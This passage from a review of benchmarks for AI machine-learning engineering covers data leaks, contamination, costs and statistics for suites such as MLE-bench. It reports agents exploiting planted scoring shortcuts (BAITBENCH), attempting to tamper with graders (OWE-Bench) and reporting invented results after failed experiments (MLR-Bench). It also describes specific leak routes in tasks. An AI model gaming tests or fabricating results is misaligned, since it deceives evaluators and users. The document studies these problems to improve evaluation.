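| Gesture recognition | Test files contain the answers | No |
| Smartphone location | A leftover file allows a perfect score | No |
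| Kidney segmentation (HuBMAP) | Files supplied with the test images allow a near-perfect score | No |
| Toxic comments | Top and median human scores almost coincide | Yes |
| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | Top and median human scores almost coincide | Yes |
| Tabular Playground, May 2022 | Top and median human scores almost coincide | Yes |
| Catheter placement in X-rays | The example submission lacks some columns | Yes |
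| Speech recognition | Too wide a range of test labels, and no clean separation of speakers between training and test data | No |
| Atom pairs in molecules | Structural data for the test molecules is missing | No |
| Neutrino detection | The data fails an integrity check | No |

The data for the competition on requests for free pizza includes the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. Only a successful request has a giver, so the field reveals the outcome. An agent can benefit from this without noticing, because a model trained on all the fields will learn that a username means success. OpenAI's list recommends dropping the competition.

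The gesture task asks for the sequence of gestures that a person makes in a recording. Chan and colleagues built a new test set from one batch of labelled training recordings, but the data files still list each gesture with the frames where it begins and ends. Sorting that list by starting frame gives the right answer without a trained model. The smartphone task has a similar fault, which an agent discovered. In a bug report titled *Google Smartphone Decimeter Challenge 2022*, EdanToledo traced it to a file that is in MLE-bench's version but not in Kaggle's own test folder. The file is there because MLE-bench's test set for this task also comes from training data. With it, an agent can reach an error of zero, far better than any human entrant.

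These two leaks are side effects of how MLE-bench makes its test sets. Applying the same procedure to hundreds more competitions would probably produce leaks at a similar rate.

A leak inflates a score only if the agent uses it. In *ReX-MLE*, a study of agents on medical images, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) ran three agents on the kidney task. The best reached an overlap of 0.13 with the correct outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a human benchmark of 0.95. Evidently none of the three used the leaked information. A more capable agent might find and use it, and its score would then overstate its skill at the task.

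One faulty task can move an average by 1.3 points in a suite of 75 tasks, 4.5 points in a suite of 22 and 7.7 points in a suite of 13. Medals are also a poor measure of skill in the three competitions where top and median human scores almost coincide, because tiny differences in score decide who wins one. These three competitions make up almost 14 points of a Lite score.

Faults also lead people to change the suite. In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), the developers of the agent Orze report medals in 20 of 22 competitions. They left out the taxi-fare competition because their grader ranked its scores the wrong way round, and replaced it with Spaceship Titanic, which is not in Lite. Orze won gold in the replacement. On the official 22, with no medal counted for the taxi task, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%. Two other Lite competitions, on insults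 and whale calls, have closed permanently. According to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), their official data is gone, so newcomers can no longer download the full suite from Kaggle.

### Agents that saw their test scores

OpenAI marks a leaderboard entry for known leakage when the entry's developers say their agent used leaked test labels. Two entries have the mark: Disarray, the top entry, and LoongFlow, which has a medal rate of 62.7%. In the public discussion of *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026), a critic pointed out that LoongFlow graded every candidate solution against the hidden test answers and used the score to decide which candidates to develop further. The critic compared this to training on the test set and asked for a separate leaderboard. An OpenAI maintainer replied that developers did not have to publish their code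 or full method, and accepted the entry.

warlockee describes Disarray as disqualified for test-set feedback too. The four competitions with leaked answers could explain only part of its lead over the best unmarked entries, but feedback from the test set can help in all 75. An agent that sees its test score at every step could gain even more than the 9 to 13 points that Toledo found for choosing only the final solution that way. Disarray's entry is therefore not good evidence of progress beyond the 61.3% of the best unmarked entries.

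An unmarked entry may have the same problem, because the mark depends on what developers disclose. When the leaderboard had 26 entries, 12 had no public source code. OpenAI later moved the two marked agents to a separate table, and on 24 April 2026 it paused new submissions. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) links the pause to concerns about fairness and comparability. Developers who submit results now have to declare that their scaffold gives the agent no signals from the test set.

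### Knowledge from training and from the web

Contamination can help an agent even when the files it is given contain no leaked answers, because its language model may have been trained on the winners' write-ups or the dataset itself. Chan and colleagues looked for this in two ways, both with GPT-4o.

They first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. For the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, they calculated the average probability the model gave to each successive token. A high average suggests the model saw the text in training. They found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's performance. But this test compares competitions with each other, so it would miss a benefit from familiarity that raised performance on all of them about equally.

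In the second test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and every reference to Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The standard errors of 1.0 and 0.6 points give a 95% interval of about ±2.3 points for the difference, so recognising the description could still have contributed more than a quarter of the original score. A model could also recognise a competition from its data, which the rewriting did not disguise. In an early experiment, GPT-4's base model was given part of the table from Kaggle's Titanic competition and correctly produced the next several rows.

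Chan and colleagues also compared the code of medal-winning submissions with the 50 top public notebooks for each competition. No submission exceeded the 60% similarity threshold. This rules out wholesale copying, but an agent can still remember which kind of model won and write its own code for it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse of strategies is hard to detect and that their findings for GPT-4o may not hold for later models.

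Kenia and colleagues tested whether knowing the winning strategy helps by giving three agents based on GPT-5 the first-place team's report for each of ten medical competitions in MLE-bench. Of the 30 results, nine improved, 16 got worse and five stayed the same. The reports did not include full code, and the agents often failed to implement the reports' strategies. If remembered strategies help as little, contamination would have added little to these agents' scores on such tasks.

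Jin and colleagues found the opposite with newer agents and better-prepared advice. They collected 160 Kaggle competitions, set 12 aside as test tasks, and had an agent distil lessons from the winning solutions to the other 148. They excluded any competition that a test task could have influenced, such as a later edition of the same contest. The lessons raised an agent's average normalised score by 123.9%, and the gain was significant on 11 of the 12 tasks. The agents had no access to the solutions of their own test tasks, so the gain shows how much written advice can help an agent that is able to use it. The test tasks were fairly quick to run, which probably made the advice easier to apply than in medical imaging.

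Some agents on the MLE-bench leaderboard search the web while they work. Jin and colleagues note that such a search can return the winning write-up for the competition the agent is being tested on. Blocking that competition by name is not enough, because entrants in a later edition may reuse its solution. For instance, a gold-medal notebook from the second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest on Kaggle contains code from the winner of the first.

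Evidence that models memorise test data has grown stronger in 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some models wrote out other test questions in full, with their answers. The paper also cites audits in which a coding agent stated hidden test requirements in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. Memorised answers are less directly useful in machine-learning engineering, where the agent must train a model to make the predictions. Still, the results make it harder to assume that newer models are as unaffected as GPT-4o appeared to be in 2024.

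### Shortcuts and attacks on the scorer

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the way a task measures success. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three machine-learning tasks to measure how often this happens. Each task contains a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one.

In the first task, the records come in groups, as if several came from the same device. Each group's values are shifted by a fixed amount that an agent can't predict from the other data. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up a group's known values instead of predicting them. This doesn't work on the hidden test set, which contains only new groups. In the second task, the public test set contains near-copies of training records. In the third, the labels are random, so an agent can beat 50% accuracy only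 by fitting the public answers.

Across seven agents, judges classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting the shortcut. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The overall rate was 82.5% on the task with groups and 16.3% on the one with random labels. Half the runs included an explicit warning against such shortcuts, but the warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%.

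It is debatable whether all of this counts as cheating. In the runs without the warning, the agents were told to improve the public score, and using a group's identifier does improve it. But the rate was still 54% in runs with the warning, where that defence doesn't apply. Either way, the reported gain disappears on new data, which is bad for someone who wants a good model.

MLE-bench's speech task accidentally contains a similar shortcut. If the same speakers appear in the training and test data, a model can benefit from having been trained on a particular voice. A hidden test set can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work on it, and the benchmark's hidden test set also shares speakers with the training data.

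Direct attacks on scoring software seem to be rarer, at least where designers have prepared for them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, used language models to read all 2,912 runs by 14 AI models and checked every reported finding by hand. In 38 runs (1.3%), the agent tried to exploit the scoring rather than do the work. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the benchmark grades with its own clean copy of the code. Eight attempts earned some credit by exploiting the task itself. Setting those scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

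The figures of 1.3% and 57.1% differ mostly because Prasad and colleagues planted an easy shortcut in every task, while *OWE-Bench* counted spontaneous attempts in tasks built to resist them. The lower figure is encouraging for carefully protected benchmarks but a poor guide to older ones. An audit in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found several weaknesses in MLE-bench's scoring set-up. Patches keep the private answers out of the agent's environment and limit the format checker's feedback. The remaining weakness is that many test examples come from public Kaggle data that an agent with internet access may be able to find.

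### From Kaggle to medical imaging

Even a score earned fairly may not carry over to other work. ReX-MLE (2025; conference version 2026) has 20 medical-imaging challenges, such as outlining strokes in brain scans or finding diseased teeth in X-rays. Kenia and colleagues tested three agents known from MLE-bench, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, with GPT-5 as the model and 24 hours per task. The agents' average percentiles were 9.1, 4.5 and 12.2, respectively. Of the 60 results, 32 were in the 0th percentile and three more had no valid submission. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 had a medal rate of 35.1% on MLE-bench.

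The percentiles make the drop look larger than it is. Kenia and colleagues ranked the agents against only the ten best human competitors in each challenge, or fewer where ten were not available, so an agent in the 0th percentile finished behind all of them but not necessarily behind everyone who entered. The raw scores are a better guide, and many are very poor. On the stroke task, the agents' overlap with the correct outlines was between 0.00 and 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the human benchmark.

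The failures have several possible causes. Many medical scans are three-dimensional, and the agents handled the specialised file formats and preprocessing badly. They also typically used only 10% to 20% of the graphics processor's memory. Every challenge except one, judging the quality of CT scans, required a folder of prediction files instead of a single table. R&D-Agent reached the 50th percentile on that challenge, one of its better results, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar output formats rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

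Kenia and colleagues conclude that neither more time nor a different model fixes the problem, but they tested this on only four challenges, with mixed results. With 72 hours instead of 24, R&D-Agent's average on those four rose from 25.0 to 33.3 and ML-Master's from 0 to 14.5, while AIDE's fell from 16.5 to 6.3. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude raised ML-Master's overlap on the stroke task from 0.00 to 0.65. That was still only the 25th percentile, but the large improvement suggests that the choice of model mattered a lot.

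Newer agents do much better on at least some of this work. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026) compared agents with nnU-Net, a specialist system for outlining structures in medical images. On two-dimensional tasks, 79% of the agents' outlines had an overlap score no more than 0.05 below nnU-Net's. On datasets released after the models' training ended, the median run reached 96% of nnU-Net's score, so memory of those datasets can't explain the result. These findings don't cover the three-dimensional scans that dominate ReX-MLE, but they suggest that the failures of 2025 were partly due to the limits of that year's agents. Even so, a score on one family of tasks can be a poor predictor of scores on another.

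### A live test on search rankings

An industrial study, *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, November 2026), is evidence in the other direction. It used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to improve a Meta model that ranks the suggestions users see when they tap a search bar. In each experiment, the agents proposed a change, wrote the code, trained the new model and kept the change if it reduced prediction error by enough. In 31 days they completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 changes, which together reduced the error measure by about 3.4%.

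Li and colleagues then showed the improved model to some users and the existing one to others for more than a week. Search volume was 0.23% higher with the new model, with a 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.38%. It was also higher than with a freshly retrained version of the old model. But suggestions took longer to appear, and the agents had no instruction to consider this delay.

The live test is much stronger evidence than the 325 acceptances. To be accepted, a change had to beat an unchanged model trained in the same round by at least the average difference between past runs of unchanged models. If such differences follow a normal distribution, a change with no effect would be accepted about 21% of the time, and 1,097 such changes would produce about 230 acceptances. The true number of false acceptances is probably lower, since many proposed changes made the model worse. Li and colleagues treat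 the acceptances as search decisions, not proven improvements. The live test used new data from real users, so luck in the earlier selection can't explain its result.

The study also describes an earlier version in which the agents optimised a measure of click prediction that gave too much weight to easy cases. Their gains did not reliably carry over to users, and more experiments on that measure would not have helped. Engineers diagnosed the problem and chose a new measure that gave 70% of the weight to what users did after clicking. They also suggested ideas when progress stalled and kept a list of approaches that had failed, so that the agents could avoid them.

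The result therefore shows that agents can do useful machine-learning engineering on a large commercial system when people set the goal and check the outcome. But it is a single live result from one company. The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, and Li and colleagues did not test what their engineers would have achieved with the same resources, so the study can't show how the agents compare with people.

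### Whose score is it?

Besides the model and the scaffold, a score depends on the hardware, the time limit and any outside knowledge the agent can reach. OpenAI recommends one A10 graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours per MLE-bench task. LoongFlow's developers used either two A10s or two H20s, and Orze's used an H100 with 80 gigabytes. Time limits on the leaderboard range from 12 to 36 hours. ReX-MLE scores also come from different hardware. Kenia and colleagues used H100s, while *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (2026) reports running a newer agent on the same 20 challenges with a 48-gigabyte A6000.

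Adding tasks can't separate these influences. If one agent has better hardware on every task, its advantage will be just as large over 750 tasks as over 75. Giving both agents the same model doesn't make the comparison fair either. *AgentGA* (2026) points out that two scaffolds may draw on that model's prior knowledge of Kaggle to different degrees.

To measure the effect of one part of a system, researchers have to change that part and hold the rest fixed. Prasad and colleagues did this when they moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their makers' scaffolds to a shared one. The rate of shortcut-taking rose by 4.7 points for one model and fell by 4.2 for the other, and neither change was significant. Li and colleagues used the same model throughout their study, so their results show that a better loop around the model can help, but not how much a better model would have added. The results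 therefore can't establish their claim that the loop's design matters more than the model.

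## Why are there so few tasks, and what would strengthen the evidence?

Machine-learning engineering tasks are slow to run and slow to build. An MLE-bench evaluation takes up to 5,400 GPU-hours at the recommended three 24-hour runs on each of the 75 competitions, or 225 days on a single graphics processor. Downloading and preparing the 3.3 terabytes of data takes another two days, according to Chan and colleagues. There are also model fees to pay. In 2024, one pass of o1-preview through the suite used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens.

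### What tasks cost

Fees per run vary more than 20-fold between 2026 models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran agents three times on each of several long AI research and development tasks, and estimates average fees of $3.9 per task for LongCat-2.0, $16.5 for GPT-5.5 and $89.9 for Claude Opus 4.7. At those prices, the 225 runs of a full MLE-bench evaluation would cost between about $900 and $20,000, excluding hardware. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median fees for testing one agent on eight general agent benchmarks at about $800 in total.

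Small suites cost less to run. Garikaparthi and colleagues estimate that running all of ResearchGym costs over $300 in fees and another $360 in GPU time. Grading can add to the cost when a language model does it. PaperBench has 20 tasks in which agents reproduce published papers. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of a full evaluation on these tasks at about $832 under its grading set-up, and notes that this limits how often anyone can repeat it.

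Building a good new task takes days of skilled work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has eight tasks that test how well a model chooses experiments, which a fixed coding agent carries out. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task takes 30 hours to design and implement. Testing one model, with six runs per task, takes up to 1,920 hours on an H100 graphics processor. They also recruited 24 experts for the human comparison and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

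Paying human experts to attempt the tasks for comparison is probably the largest expense. METR paid about $1,855 per expert attempt on RE-Bench, so its 71 attempts cost roughly $132,000, or almost $19,000 for each of the seven tasks. At that rate, MLE-bench's 75 tasks would cost about $1.4 million. MLE-bench avoids this expense because Kaggle competitors had already attempted its tasks, which helps explain why it has ten times as many.

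### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Suppose preparing a task costs a and each run costs b. A benchmark with n tasks and K runs per task then costs n(a + Kb), so a budget B pays for n = B / (a + Kb) tasks. Putting this into the formula for the variance of an average over tasks gives

variance = (τ² + σ²/K) × (a + Kb) / B

where τ² is the between-task variance and σ² the run-to-run variance. Multiplied out, only two terms depend on K. One is Kτ²b, which grows with more runs, and the other is σ²a/K, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

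K = √(σ²a / (τ²b))

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same rule for coding tests. Under this rule, the best number of runs per task does not depend on the budget, so extra money should go to more tasks.

For example, the 2023 GPT-4 agent on MLAgentBench had variances of 0.066 between tasks and 0.117 between runs. Assume that converting an existing competition into a task costs $60, a run also costs $60, and the budget is $12,000. The formula gives K = 1.33, which means one or two runs per task.

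| Runs per task | Tasks the budget pays for | Standard error for the wider class of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 2 | 66 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 22 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 9 | 8.9 |

If a hand-built task costs $3,000 (30 hours at an assumed $100 an hour), the best number of runs per task rises to about nine, but only for someone who builds the suite to test a single agent. If the suite is used to test 50 agents, each agent's share of the $3,000 is $60, and the best number falls back to one or two. A public benchmark that many groups will use should therefore have many tasks, even if each one is expensive to make.

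The rule requires estimates of both variances, and one run per task can't separate them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs on each task always agreed, one run per task would give the exact score, but you couldn't tell from single runs that they would agree. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems gave a usable estimate. The estimates can be rough because the curve is flat near its minimum, as the first three rows of the table show.

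Using variances from another kind of test is riskier. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, and about 80% of the problems had the same result all five times. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model in that study, but by 40% for the GPT-4 agent on MLAgentBench.

Now suppose the suite is fixed at seven tasks. The same $12,000 pays for 28 runs on each. With the same variances, the standard error is 2.4 points for those seven tasks but 10.0 points for the wider class of tasks, and more runs can't bring the second figure below 9.7. The runs are still worth buying to find out which of two agents does better on this suite.

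Those runs need not be spread evenly. If an agent always solves or always fails three of the seven tasks and has a 50% chance on the other four, 70 runs spread evenly give a standard error of 4.5 points for the suite. One run on each of the three predictable tasks and the remaining 67 on the other four would reduce it to 3.5 points. But nobody knows beforehand which tasks are predictable. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes a method for estimating this as the runs proceed, and notes that the estimation draws on the same budget of runs. Even five failures in five runs could mean a success rate of zero or of 20%.

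Evaluators can also make room for repeated runs by skipping some tasks at random, provided the interval accounts for the skipped ones. How many they can skip depends on the benchmark, and a suite of seven tasks is too small to skip any. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public results using only part of each benchmark and checked whether the comparisons between agents came out the same. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and for SWE-bench Lite even 95% left more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided.

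### Where more tasks could come from

MLS-Bench shows that a research group can build 140 tasks. Three other projects have more, on paper.

| Suite | Tasks | Tasks used to compare models | Who or what checks the tasks or results | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Dojo | Over 200 | 50 | Researchers choose and prepare tasks; programs score results | Kaggle leaderboards |
| MLE-Smith | 606 | 50 | Programs, a language model and a trial run by an agent | None |
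| MLR-Bench | 201 | 201 for ideas and proposals, 10 for experiments | Language models grade the results | Ten expert reviewers |

*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) combines 68 competitions from MLE-bench, 74 from a similar benchmark called DSBench and 75 newly prepared ones, with duplicates removed. It scores an agent by the share of human competitors it beats, so results can still be compared with human performance. But 150 of the tasks are for training agents, which leaves 50 for evaluation, fewer than in MLE-bench. The selection of those 50 favours competitions that earlier benchmarks already used, including the Lite set, so good results on both MLE-Dojo and MLE-bench are not fully independent evidence.

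MLE-Dojo is also a less realistic test of choosing a final model. Agents can submit as often as their 15 steps allow and see their score against the true answers each time, and the published score is the better of two runs. Its tasks are light by design, neither for beginners nor too difficult. They need less compute as a result, but they leave out the large datasets and long training runs that make some of MLE-bench's competitions hard. The 150 training tasks may turn out to be the more useful part of MLE-Dojo.

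The same group tried to remove the manual work altogether. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gave 300 Kaggle datasets to a system of agents based on GPT-5. One agent proposes up to three prediction problems per dataset, another writes the data split, instructions and scoring program, and a third puts everything into a standard format. Fixed checks confirm that the files work, a language model looks for unclear instructions and leaked answers, and a test agent tries to solve the task. Of 807 generated tasks, 606 passed, at an average cost of $0.78 per task.

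That price may leave out the rejected tasks, although including them would raise it only to about $1.04. Stricter selection raises the price more. In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how agents reason about what others know, each candidate task cost $0.74 to generate, but only about one in 13 passed all the checks, so each accepted task cost $9.70. That is still far less than the price of a run. When tasks are this cheap, the best choice under the budget formula is to run each one once, and the money saved could pay for people to check the tasks. If an hour of checking cost $100 and a run cost $60, the best number of runs per task would still be only one or two.

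The automatic checks may still miss many faults. Four of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench had leaks, and at that rate about 32 of 606 tasks would give away their answers. GPT-5 both writes and reviews the MLE-Smith tasks, so it may miss its own mistakes. The pipeline in *MLExpert* converts old Kaggle competitions automatically, but people then remove tasks with label or scoring faults.

The 606 tasks are not independent either, since they come from 224 datasets, an average of 2.7 tasks each. If tasks from one dataset are as closely related as the mathematics problems that Qiu generated from templates, all 606 are equivalent to about 270 independent tasks. If they are only as related as bugs in the same software project, the figure is about 570. Either number would be far more than any hand-built suite has.

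To test whether generated tasks are realistic, Qiang and colleagues compared eight models on 50 generated tasks and 50 tasks from MLE-Dojo. They rated the models with Elo scores, which are based on head-to-head wins and losses. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.982, but much of that comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top and two GPT-4o models far behind at the bottom. Among the five models in between, the correlation is about 0.73, so the paper's claim that the two sets are statistically indistinguishable is too strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came sixth of eight on generated text and table problems, although it led on both kinds in MLE-Dojo. The generated tasks can separate a strong model from a weak one, but there is little evidence yet that they rank similar models correctly.

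The 201 tasks in *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) come from descriptions of workshops at three machine-learning conferences. For each task, an agent produces a research paper on the workshop's theme. In place of a numerical score, two language models grade the work for qualities such as novelty and soundness. The tasks cover parts of research that no Kaggle competition tests, including choosing a problem, and a paper costs only $1.15 to $2.40 to produce.

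The figure of 201 applies only to ideas and proposals. The six models' average overall grades for ideas were all between 7.68 and 8.11 out of 10. For experiments and complete papers, Chen and colleagues picked ten tasks by hand, most of them on trustworthy AI. In eight of the ten, the coding agent reported results from invented or placeholder data, a problem that grading the proposals alone would not reveal. This typically happened after the agent's experiments had failed to run.

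Chen and colleagues found that their automatic judge differed from human reviewers no more than the reviewers differed from each other, and that it caught more invented results because it could read the code. But finding no significant difference doesn't show that the automatic judge and the human reviewers are equally good. Two of the three models that wrote the papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also the judges. If a judge gives higher scores to papers in its own style, grading another 200 papers would only measure that bias more precisely.

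### Learning more from the tasks that exist

Dong and colleagues' graded credit gets more information out of each run. Statistical models can also do this, but they depend on stronger assumptions.

Item response theory, which comes from school testing, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty d. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, the chance that an agent solves a task is

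1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Results from many agents show which tasks are hard, so they can be used to compare agents that attempted different tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, has such results from 101 agents that each attempted 89 tasks five times. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* uses them to study whether testing agents on only some of the tasks would be enough.

The Rasch model assumes that a task that is hard for one agent is hard for all. The 2023 results on MLAgentBench contradict this, since GPT-4 without the research log did far better than Claude 1 on ogbn-arxiv and far worse on House Prices. More elaborate versions of the model allow for several abilities, but estimating those abilities requires more tasks.

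With few tasks, the model adds no precision. If all agents attempt the same tasks equally often, it ranks them in the same order as their average scores. Even if the difficulties are known perfectly and all seven tasks suit the agent's level, the 95% interval for its chance of solving such a task is 19% to 81% after one run on each. With 20 tasks, the interval is 29% to 71%. The model also gives an infinite ability estimate to an agent that solves all seven.

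Hierarchical Bayesian models assume that the tasks' true success rates come from a common distribution, and move each task's observed rate towards the overall average. The adjustment is stronger for tasks with fewer runs. GPT-4's 87.5% on ogbn-arxiv came from eight runs, and with the variances above it would shrink to about 76%. This is a sensible way to correct for luck in single tasks, and it also helps identify noisy tasks that need more runs.

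The common distribution is hard to estimate from a few tasks. Even if the true rates follow a normal distribution and the runs have no noise, the 95% interval for the between-task standard deviation runs from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate with seven tasks, and from 0.76 to 1.46 times with 20. On a small suite, the width of the final interval therefore depends heavily on the prior, so anyone who uses such a model should show the result under several priors. The model also assumes that nothing known in advance sets one task apart from the others, which is doubtful for a suite that mixes beginners' exercises with research problems.

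Progress within a run also provides information, since two agents may end with the same score although one got there in half the time. Jaffe and Sherburn measure this difference with a compute multiplier, which is the GPU time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needs. They compare each pair of runs at the weaker run's final score. If the expert finishes at some score after 40 hours and the model passes it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3.

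The 95% interval for that figure is wide (1.15 to 4.37) despite six runs per task, because there are only eight tasks and Opus 5.5 refused one of them. Hourly scores from a single run are not independent, since each solution builds on earlier ones. The measure also assumes that speed matters in the same way at every level. A run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier however poor it is, and a run that passes the expert's best result gets no extra credit. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by also comparing models with GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 and converting between the scales.

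The choice of measure can change the apparent trend. The leading models' performance has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before, when measured by the compute multiplier. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout when measured by final score relative to the expert. Both trends come from the same runs, and a study that published only one would mislead its readers.

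### A reporting standard

Better reporting costs almost nothing, since the evaluator already has the data. Four items would let readers do most of the calculations for themselves.

| What to publish | Example: the 2023 GPT-4 agent without the research log |
|---|---|
| The result on every task | From 0% on four tasks to 87.5% on ogbn-arxiv |
| The number of runs per task, including failed and missing ones | 8 |
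| The ± and which variance it covers | 22.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 points for these 11 tasks and 8.6 points for similar tasks |
| The average with each task left out | From 16.3% without ogbn-arxiv to 25.0% without a task it never solved |

Evaluators should state how they treat missing runs. For many entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard, Chan and colleagues count missing results as failures, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn leave out a task that a model refuses. Either approach can be reasonable, but they give different averages. Evaluators who repair a faulty task should also publish the repair. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) lists the tasks fixed in MLE-bench, the reasons and the exact code changes.

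The ± needs a label saying whether it applies to new problems or only to the fixed set, because the same interval can be too narrow for one and too wide for the other. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all runs as if each were a separate problem, the resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

One agent's lead over another, like a single score, needs to be recalculated with each task removed in turn. Without ogbn-arxiv, for example, GPT-4 loses its lead on those 11 tasks, and Claude 1 is ahead by 18.0% to 16.3%.

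## What can be concluded about AI doing AI research?

The large AI companies have safety policies that call for stronger precautions once a model can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Low benchmark scores help them argue that a model has not reached that point, and Google DeepMind notes that a low score on RE-Bench is stronger evidence than a high one. But companies can only make this argument while their models score badly, and by 2026 the best models passed nearly every task in some of these suites.

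### What replaced the saturated tests

OpenAI moved to its harder MLE-Bench Revised, and Google DeepMind still used RE-Bench to judge Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic has moved furthest from benchmarks. *wunan's Shortform* notes that one of Anthropic's system cards describes all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, the company asked its own staff whether Claude could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and they said no. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey as the main evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. None of this evidence was public.

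In its original review of that report, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. For example, its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields. A survey of a few people has much the same weakness as a benchmark of a few tasks, and people are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

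In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, includes a threshold based on a doubling of the speed of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses this threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automation by AI, rather than growth in computing power, could plausibly explain the difference.

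A test with no upper limit avoids saturation but can overstate AI's effect on research. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is a 17-fold improvement in eleven months, yet in August the company still put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. Anthropic's engineers also now produce about eight times as much code as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

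### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR expects the agent to complete successfully half the time. The tasks come from RE-Bench, a larger software suite called HCAST and a set of shorter problems. METR runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

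METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

The interval is so wide because the suite has few long tasks and the agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 had an estimated success rate of 80% on tasks of 1 hour 10 minutes and 50% on tasks of 12 hours. On a logistic curve through those two points, the success rate on tasks of 24 hours is still 40%. If the agent had solved three more of the 31 long tasks, raising its success rate on them by about ten percentage points, its horizon would have been roughly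 24 hours instead of 12.

Repeating the same tasks more times would not make the estimate of the agent's success rate much more precise. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was around 50%, running each task six times instead of once reduces the standard error by only 15%.

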